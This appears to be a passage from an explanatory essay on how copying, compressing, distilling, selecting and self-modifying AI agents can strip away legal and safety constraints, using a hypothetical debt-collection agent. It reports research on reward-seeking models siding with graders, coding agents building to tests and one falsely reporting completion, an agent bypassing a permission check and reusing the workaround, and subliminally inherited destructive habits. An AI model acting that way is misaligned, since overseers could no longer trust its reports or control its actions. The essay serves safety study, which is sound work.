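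The program also broke the law. Many of its orders were short sales, which are sales of shares the seller doesn't own. American rules require a broker to mark such orders as short and to have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares in time. The program marked them as ordinary sales, and Knight had made no arrangements to borrow the shares. Knight separately violated the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. For example, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but no program enforced the limit.

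Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

The eighth server held an uncorrupted copy of the old version, so it would have passed a checksum test against that version. Comparing the eight servers with each other was the only way to find the fault, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found it. After the attempted repair, all eight servers matched, so comparing them would no longer have revealed a fault.

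### What a copy can lose when its code is intact

Knight's eighth server lacked new code. A copy can have all its code and still be incomplete, because much of what keeps an agent within the law lies outside the program. The collection agent might lose any of the following:

| What the copy lacks | How it happens | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | They are in a separate file, and the copy starts with the defaults | Record calls in California without asking |
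| Location limits | The old network enforced them, and the copy runs on a new one | Call people in a state whose law nobody has checked |
| Limits on permissions | Someone gives the copy an administrator's account to get it working | Change or delete debtors' records |
| Logs | Nobody connects the copy to the shared record of calls | Call a debtor whom another copy has just called |
| A supervisor | Requests for approval go to an address that no one reads | Go ahead anyway, if the program treats silence as consent |

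Losing the call logs can lead a copy to break the law, though it may look like only a paperwork problem. The American limit of seven calls in seven days applies to the collector and the debt, however many copies of the agent the collector runs. Ten copies that each count only their own calls could phone the same person about the same debt 70 times in a week, and each copy's log would look lawful. This can happen even if every copy is perfect, because a counter designed for one program misses the calls made by the other nine.

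A sensible precaution is to prevent the program from starting unless it can load its settings, reach the shared log and get a reply from its supervisor. A copy missing any of these won't run, and someone will notice quickly. This works for copies the company makes itself, but less well for software that copies itself, because a variant without the start-up check would run anywhere. In Maxwell's design for a self-copying storage service, a successful child becomes independent of its parent, so the loss of its supervisor is intended.

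### Compressed models

People often want an inexact copy of an AI model because the original is too large or too expensive to run. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each of the model's weights to one of a few values. A 4-bit copy allows only sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Because the copy is supposed to differ from the original, a checksum cannot show whether it has lost anything important.

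Developers usually check that the compressed copy still writes and reasons well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed copies of six small models to see whether this check is enough. In nine of the copies, answer quality held up or improved, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The table counts these nine by compression method. GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text to decide how to round.

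| Method | Copies tested | Quality held, refusals fell by at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

The three 4-bit methods had very different results, so the number of bits does not reliably predict a method's effect. In November, Kaya (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* with three small models, one of which Kadadekar had also tested. After 4-bit compression, one model became more likely to continue a harmful answer that had already begun. Another refused more requests, including some harmless ones. The third showed no clear change.

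Kaya also altered the weights at random, by the same total amount as the rounding had, and this had almost no effect on average. When Kaya applied the mirror image of the real rounding error, the behaviour shifted in the opposite direction. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which cannot be identified from a copy's file size or how well it predicts text. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each compressed version with its original, using many test requests, because even mild compression changed individual answers without changing the overall rate.

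As well as refusing harmful requests, a model needs to avoid discrimination to stay within the law. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested whether compression makes models more likely to give stereotyped answers. Three models were given more than 12,000 questions about people of different ages, sexes, races, religions and incomes. Each question contained too little information to answer, so the correct reply was always that one couldn't tell. On the questions where the original model had never given the stereotyped answer in five attempts, copies compressed to 4 bits gave it at least once for 2.2% to 5.6% of the questions, and copies compressed to 3 bits did so for 6% to 21%.

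Chance explains only a little of that. An answer that never came up in five attempts may come up in the next five, but the figure for 8-bit copies was below 1%. The effect was largest for income, which most American discrimination law doesn't cover. Rath and Maliakkal argue that ordinary quality measures miss the problem. They report in their abstract that the models' error in predicting text rose by less than 3% at 4 bits, although their detailed results show rises of 2.8% to 10.5%. A rise of 10.5% might have alerted a careful developer that something was wrong, but it wouldn't have shown that the problem was discrimination.

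Systems can also compress the text a model receives, including its brief, to save computing time. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are compressed. It suggests that developers train the compressor only to preserve meaning, and that the features that trigger a refusal get lost. Adding those features back restored much of the safe behaviour.

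### Models trained on other models' output

Distillation is a less exact kind of copying. A developer has one model, the teacher, answer many questions, and then trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. If the training set contains only correct answers to chemistry questions, the student doesn't learn from them when to refuse.

Several papers report that safe behaviour gets lost this way. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning without the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises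 Safety* (2026) suggests that small weaknesses in a teacher can become serious ones in its student, though part of that result could be because the student forgot earlier safety training.

Student models can also acquire unwanted traits that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment in which they instructed a model to love cats and had it continue number sequences. They then trained a second model on the results, which contained only numbers, and it tended to name cats as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning.

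In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tried the same thing with a habit that, unlike a fondness for cats, could easily be unlawful. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then carried out tasks that required no deletion, such as listing records. The researchers removed every example that named a deletion tool or contained a word like "erase", and trained students on the rest.

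The researchers tested the students in a simulated system where tool calls took effect. Students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the same model without the training. Because this kind of training might make any model hastier, the researchers also trained a control student. Its teacher had learned from the same tasks, but with reversible actions. The control student's rate was 11.2%, so most of the increase came from the original teacher's habit. Such an agent could delete records that a court had ordered a company to keep.

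The researchers had another AI model search the training data for any hint of deletion. It removed one example out of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The students may have picked up the habit from which examples were kept, because the earlier filter had thrown out between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's output and almost nothing from the other teachers. If so, no single example would look suspicious. But when a task clearly prohibited destruction, students usually caused it in 3% of trials or fewer.

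The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler test of the first action an agent would choose, three students trained in the same way picked a destructive action in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. More fundamentally, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed from those in training. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may not carry over to full retraining. But LoRA is popular because it is cheap, and a company may well use the same standing instructions in deployment as in training.

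Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to ordinary practice in October. They made two versions of one teacher. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people when this helped it reach a business goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers. They trained students on these and gave them dilemmas of the business kind:

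| Student | Avoided harm, cautious teacher | Avoided harm, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Granite comes from a different company than the teacher, so the effect does not require the two models to be related. The effect was weaker with a second teacher, and almost absent in Granite. The students also did not consistently become more likely to comply with openly harmful requests.

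Part of the signal lies in the roughly 2% of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ones as ordinary as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a hidden trait comes through more strongly as the number of training examples grows from 10,000 to 60,000. A company that uses more data to get a more capable student may therefore also get more of the teacher's faults.

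### Why inherited faults are worse

Suppose a program makes ten copies of itself, each of which makes ten more, and so on, so that the fourth generation has 10,000 copies. A random error in one of those 10,000 affects only that copy. An error in one of the first ten copies reaches 1,000 of the 10,000, and a fault in the original program reaches them all.

Faults that arise separately in each clone and faults inherited from the parent can produce the same average number of faulty clones but carry different risks. If each of 10,000 clones independently has a 1% chance of a fault, the company can expect about 100 faulty clones, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 1% chance that the parent has a fault that every clone inherits, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. It will probably be zero, but if it isn't, the company commits the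 same breach everywhere at once. Waymo's taxis could do this when a single update put the same defect into all 3,067 of them.

Independent faults are also easier to catch, because the faulty copy behaves differently from the rest. A company could run three copies and act only on an answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If all three inherited the same fault, they will give the same wrong answer, and comparing them won't reveal it.

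The one advantage of an inherited fault is that a single correction to the parent can repair every copy that still receives updates. That requires knowing which copies came from which parent. Dang and colleagues want developers to record which teacher a model learned from, and the same kind of record would help with compressed copies. Kaya notes that these copies often come from a third party who made them with a single command, so thousands of companies that have never dealt with each other may be running the same faulty file.

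## Choosing which versions survive: how selection can remove legal limits

Suppose the company stops trying to keep every copy of its collection agent the same. Instead, each week it runs several variants, keeps the one that collects the most money, and makes the next week's variants from it. This fitness measure doesn't include whether the agent asks before recording a call or stops phoning at nine in the evening, so the agent can lose both habits without anyone deciding to drop them. How quickly that happens depends mostly on whether obeying the law reduces the amount the agent collects.

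### When the score ignores a legal constraint

Selection doesn't protect a constraint that has no effect on the score, whether the damage comes from random copying errors or from updates. But updates can damage a constraint much more often, for example when someone shortens the agent's instructions and cuts the sentence about asking before recording a call. If each generation has a 2% risk of losing the constraint, the share of lineages (lines of descent from one version to the next) that still have it after n generations is 0.98^n. After 50 generations, or about a year of weekly updates, that is 36%.

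| Risk of loss per generation | Still have it after 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost none |

The 2% is an invented figure. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that a lost constraint is never restored. If a test instead finds and restores the missing constraint in 18% of the affected lineages each generation, the share of lineages with the constraint settles at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%. The company could also build every new version from a checked master copy rather than from last week's version. Losses then wouldn't accumulate, and only about 2% of versions would lack the constraint at any time.

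Selection can preserve a constraint if versions without it score lower and so leave fewer copies, but this reduction has to exceed the rate at which copies lose the constraint. Suppose 2% of copies lose it in each generation. If versions without the constraint leave 5% fewer copies, about 40% of versions will lack it in the long run (2% divided by 5%). If they leave only 1% fewer, the constraint eventually disappears.

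### When obeying the law costs something

Many constraints do cost money. An agent that stops phoning at nine misses the debtors who only pick up later. Suppose that variants without this limit leave 105 copies for every 100 that lawful versions leave, and that they start as 1% of the population. There is then one lawbreaking version for every 99 lawful ones, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. The two kinds are equally common when 1.05^n = 99, so

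n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations.

After another 94 generations, the lawbreaking variants make up 99% of the population. They reach half of the population in less than two years with weekly updates, and in about three months with daily copying. Reaching half would take 462 generations instead of 94 with a 1% advantage, and 25 with a 20% advantage. At the original advantage, variants that begin as one in ten thousand need 189 generations, only twice as long as the 94.

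If every version starts out lawful, the 2% risk of loss alone leaves 36% of versions with the constraint after 50 generations. Adding the 5% advantage lowers that to about 10%.

These figures assume a large population, in which luck averages out, a constant advantage, and no enforcement of the law. Fairly weak enforcement can reverse the result. If the company or a regulator removes a share q of the lawbreaking versions in each generation, those versions grow by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − q) relative to the lawful ones. Their share therefore shrinks whenever q is more than about 4.8%. At 10%, lawbreaking versions that made up half of the population would fall to 1% in about 81 generations.

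The effects of occasional crackdowns are less predictable. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of agents that share a policy and all face the same conditions at the same time. Having many copies doesn't spread the risk, because the whole lineage can vanish in one generation if every copy does something that is punished under those conditions. A regulator that shut down all the lawbreaking clones on one day would therefore end the problem until new variants arose. But if it caught 99% of them once every 100 generations, the lawbreakers would still come out slightly ahead, since 1.05^100 × 0.01 is about 1.3.

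### Program repair by deletion

Programmers have seen selection remove program behavior that no test measured. Automatic repair tools change a faulty program in many ways, run each variant on a set of tests, and keep a variant that passes. In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that their tool GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each. GenProg copied, replaced and deleted lines of code, and scored each variant by the number of tests it passed.

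Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches (the changes to the code) from GenProg and two related tools:

| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches that amounted to one deletion |
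|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of the reported fixes had not truly passed their tests, because the testing was faulty. For one image-processing library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without signalling an error, and did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the grading script, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

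Nearly all the patches that passed worked by removing functionality. Typically, only the test that exposed a bug used the affected feature, so deleting the feature removed the failure and raised the score. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs and passing patches for 27, so it did at least as well as the more elaborate tools.

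Some of the deleted code was there for protection. The image library had a badly written safety check that sometimes rejected harmless files. One test exposed this fault, but no test covered whether the check stopped dangerous files. The tools removed the whole check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

A legal constraint can disappear in the same way. Suppose the collection agent's consent check has a bug that blocks recording for some debtors who have consented. The company adds a test for those debtors but has no test in which a debtor refuses. The software would then pass every test with the check deleted, and deleting the check is simpler than repairing it.

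Deletion is common partly because so many wrong patches pass the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) studied two later tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that stops at the first passing patch will therefore usually accept a wrong one.

Better tests stopped GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the testing and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. GenProg often could not make the correct change. Selection can only keep variants that already exist, so a company that strengthens its legal tests may find that no variant passes and that someone has to write a lawful one.

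In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) looked at nearly 2,000 failed builds of Java programs. They argue that when a program passes its tests because code was deleted, this can be a useful warning that the tests are faulty. A company could check its own tests by deleting each legal constraint in turn and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, selection based on those tests doesn't favor versions that keep the constraint.

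### What has changed since 2015

Repair tools now use language models, which can write new code, and their fixes are far better than GenProg's, but a fix that passes the tests can still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the recent counts. In one of the studies it covers, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), three systems had produced 877 fixes that passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but 68 of them (8%) failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests. The study also flagged 260 fixes that behaved differently from the developers' own. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51.

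Another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe shows what a further round of selection does. Two models wrote fixes for 449 problems, then revised them using tests that they could see. The researchers kept other tests hidden:

| Model | Passed visible tests at first | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed visible tests after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
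| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave Claude 8 more fixes that passed all the tests and 14 more that passed only the visible ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 9 and 13. Revision helped both models, which are now old, but most of the apparent gain was false.

Newer agents are more likely to leave something out than to delete it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a library (code that other programmers can reuse). They checked the table's behaviour with 222 tests that ran on a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests while working, and eleven of those runs passed 221 or all 222.

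In seven of the eleven, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. The instructions had asked for reusable parts, not a demo. One run produced no library, yet the agent reported that it had finished. In the paper's words, "what it does not score becomes optional".

Eighteen runs are too few to show how common this is, and nobody in these studies tested for lawfulness. But a legal constraint is often the kind of requirement that appears in the instructions and not in the tests.

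### Training a model on what its audience prefers

The repair tools lost things that the tests ignored. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the more worrying case, in which breaking a rule might raise the score. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models were instructed to stay true to the source.

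For each source, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of misconduct. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

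| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
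| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the figures rose, but some by very little. Llama's 14% increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches per thousand, and it may be noise. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% afterwards. The paper's abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 6%. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, because it nearly tripled and the three checks agreed closely.

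How selection affects honesty depends on what the audience likes. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, sales misrepresentation and populism rose again. But even though Llama's social media posts became more popular, their disinformation fell from 5.86% to 4.39% (−25%) with training on winners, and to 5.66% (−3%) when the model also learned from comments. Qwen's social media disinformation fell from 2.70% to 2.38% (−12%) with the first method but rose to 4.79% (+77%) with the second. Its election disinformation fell from about 6.6% to 5.8% (−12%) with training on winners.

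Only some of this conduct is unlawful. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. If the case is plastic and the material matters to customers, the pitch probably breaks this law. Even in this example, GPT-4o's flag indicates only a possible violation, and the question it was given also covered pitches that merely excuse unfair practices.

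Populist speeches are lawful. The check for "disinformation" flagged any number that was not in the source. For example, one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Such errors are bad journalism, but American law rarely punishes them, and an added number may even be true. Lies about a person, however, can be defamatory, and in Britain a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct can be an election offence. Encouraging dangerous acts is also mostly lawful in the United States, unless it amounts to something like incitement to immediate violence.

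Real participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou point out that real customers may know more than simulated ones and could punish invented claims. If buyers return watch cases that turn out not to be silicone, and the company counts those returns against the score instead of counting only the first sale, honest descriptions start to have an advantage.

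### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, let a real market pick the winners, rather than researchers as in El and Zou's experiment. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months. Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose value rests mostly on publicity, and promoted it on the social network X. An agent could reproduce if its token reached a total valuation of $500,000, and was supposed to destroy itself if it failed within a set period, such as 14 days.

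Each child inherited its parent's settings file with random changes, for example to how often it posted, the wording of its prompts, or the amount of money it kept available for trading its token. The underlying language model stayed the same. The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, and its token was valued at $1.1 million.

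Survival depended largely on factors that had little to do with the settings. Traders known as snipers watched for new tokens and bought up the supply at launch, before ordinary buyers could. The developers responded by spreading money over seven candidate launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. Buyers complained of a "pre-announced rug", referring to a rug pull, a scam in which a token's creators attract buyers and then abandon it. The developers' next solution was to launch candidates at random, drop any with suspicious buying, and publish a token's address only once the trading looked natural.

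The complaint doesn't establish a breach. SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical meme coins are not securities, though fraud in selling them can still break other laws. Whether dropping a candidate token deceived its buyers would depend on what the agent or its developers had told them. Nobody assessed whether any agent's conduct was lawful. Hu and Rong leave open who would be responsible for harm done by an agent's grandchild.

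Spore.fun tied reproduction to money much as Maxwell had imagined, but its five generations are too few to show whether this leads to lawbreaking. With a 5% advantage, lawbreaking variants would grow from 1% of a population to only about 1.3% in that time, and 13 descendants are too few to reveal such a change. The developers also rewrote the launch procedure between generations, so the improvement in launches came from people, not selection.

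### Making lawful conduct a condition of survival

An obvious remedy is to check for legality when selecting variants. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, note that a scoring system that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates. They suggest making security checks part of the selection. The debt-collection company could likewise run a legal test on every variant and drop any that failed, however much money it had collected. This is safer than subtracting a penalty from the score, because a variant that commits a breach still comes out ahead if the breach brings in $150 and the penalty is only $100.

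But this selects for passing the legal test, which can differ from obeying the law. Suppose the test examines only recordings of phone calls. A variant that threatens debtors only by text message passes every week, and if threats bring in money, its descendants replace the other variants.

A fixed gap like this matters more than the share of violations that the test catches. Suppose 1% of variants break the law with a 5% advantage, and the test removes 99 in every 100 of them but always misses the same kind. That kind starts at about one in ten thousand variants but reaches half of the population after about 189 generations. A much weaker check that gives every lawbreaking variant a 10% chance of removal in each generation would make them all rarer. So the company should vary its tests and include some random checks of everything the agent does, including its text messages.

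More capable agents may also learn what the test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The paper's explanation is that working out what the grader rewards earns a high score under almost any scoring rule. An agent with this tendency might obey the law only where it expected the legal test to check.

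Adding more kinds of test closes gaps, but it may also lead selection to favour software that seeks the reward itself. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this more likely, because a general strategy of satisfying the grader's criteria succeeds more often than a separate habit for each task. This is still a hypothesis, and it is not a good reason to test less.

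Stricter tests can also reject good versions. Wu and colleagues describe an attempt to strengthen a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, in which 53 tasks received new tests that depended on details of one solution. A legal test could have the same flaw if it required exact wording for a consent question when the law accepts any clear wording. Selection would then remove lawful variants along with unlawful ones.

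Wu and colleagues recommend using different tests to choose a version than to judge it afterwards. The company could use one set of legal tests in its weekly selection and hold back a second set to judge the chosen version. If it then uses the second set to pick between two finalists, that set has become part of the selection, and the company needs new tests to judge the winner.

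## Letting an agent change itself: memory, tools, workflow and model

A company that picks its agent's next version once a week has a fixed time to review what changed, but a self-changing agent may alter itself after every phone call. It can change its memory (notes on past work that it reads before new work), its tools (small programs that it writes or downloads), its workflow (the order in which it drafts, checks and acts), or the weights of its model. An update to any of these can weaken a legal constraint even if it contains no reference to the law.

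*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks an agent's changes to itself by depth. Changes to memory and tools are the shallowest, followed by changes to the workflow and then to the model. A deeper change can affect more decisions and is harder to trace or undo.

### Memory

Suppose the collection agent tells several debtors that the company is about to sue them, which is true, and they pay the same day. The agent saves a note that mentioning a lawsuit gets debtors to pay. The note is accurate, but it leaves out that the company really was about to sue. If the agent follows the note with other debtors, it will threaten lawsuits that nobody intends to bring, which the debt-collection act forbids. Gong and colleagues warn that an agent can keep a successful strategy this way without the conditions that made it safe.

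In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested how strongly agents follow such records. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. None of the seven models made an unsafe choice without the history, but with it they made one in 71.8% of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows that misleading records can lead to unsafe choices, but not how often such records arise.

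They also ran a simulation in which the record built up by itself. A customer service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds and was given ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An employee who gave away money like this would breach a duty to the employer, and a customer whose promised refund never came might have a legal claim. This was a single simulation, but it shows that one rewarded mistake can be enough to change how an agent behaves.

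The largest drop in refusals came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. When the researchers then asked it to write malicious code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, which means that many of the requests it no longer refused still did not produce harmful code.

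Notes that an agent collects from harmless tasks can make it more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks in a web browser. To check whether any long addition to the instructions would distract a model from its safety training, they also replaced the notes with ordinary instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the ordinary instructions. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. So the content of the notes mattered, and the researchers think this is because the notes described how to get things done but never when to stop.

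In their second test, with a simulated household robot, harmful acts also rose for every model. But 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, were due more to greater competence than to weaker restraint. The notes had mainly helped the agent write its commands in the right format, so it could now carry out a harmful request that it would previously have bungled.

### Tools

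One of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested wrote a tool for removing personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool was adequate for that job, but the agent later used it on medical records, where it left in patients' ages and postal codes. Together, these can reveal who someone is. An American hospital that published such records would probably breach the federal medical privacy rule, whose standard checklist of details to remove includes full postal codes.

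To measure how often reuse goes wrong, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second called for the same tool in a situation where a security flaw would matter. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check it should have made when using it. Inspecting each new tool once would therefore miss nearly half the failures.

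Some of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that an agent would also make if it wrote a new tool for every task. Reusing a tool gives each flaw more chances to do damage. Insecure code is not always illegal, but companies that hold personal data often have a legal duty to protect it.

A bad tool can also affect the other parts of the agent. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a repair and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks without looking at the original episode. A model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the record of the original episode would then not remove it.

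### Workflow

The collection agent might start by drafting one letter and sending it. To recover more money, it changes its workflow to write three drafts and send the most persuasive, and every step of this looks like good practice. Suppose each draft independently has a 10% chance of containing an unlawful threat, and a draft with a threat is always more persuasive than one without. The chance of sending a threat then rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

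Shao and colleagues found almost exactly this when they used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's results on ordinary programming exercises. After 20 rounds, the best workflow produced three answers and chose among them. The agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and more detailed answers to harmful requests are usually more harmful.

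Simple arithmetic predicts a fall of about this size. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three attempts end that way, it will refuse in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The close match with 5.6% may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are not really independent.

### Model

Suppose the agent retrains its model on its successful calls, meaning those that ended in payment. The debt-collection act generally forbids a collector from contacting a debtor it knows has a lawyer, so a lawful agent ends the call as soon as it learns of one. Those calls bring in no money, so they never enter the training data. The agent could become less likely to end such calls, even though every call in the data was lawful.

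Shao and colleagues tested several models before and after the models trained on tasks they had created themselves. In the Absolute-Zero method, for example, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained on data it had generated did worse on standard safety tests afterwards, although the researchers had found nothing explicitly harmful in that data. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps, whereas it collapsed suddenly in the refund simulation. Another model, which operates a computer and practises on its own past failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

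The Absolute-Zero models were base models, which had not had safety training, so there was less safety to lose. But Llama 3.1 70B, a finished model that had already had this training, also became less safe after training in environments that people did not have to write.

### What the repairs achieved

The researchers tried simple fixes for most of these problems. They told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's selection step, and gave one retrained model extra safety training.

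| Part and measure | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model: safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

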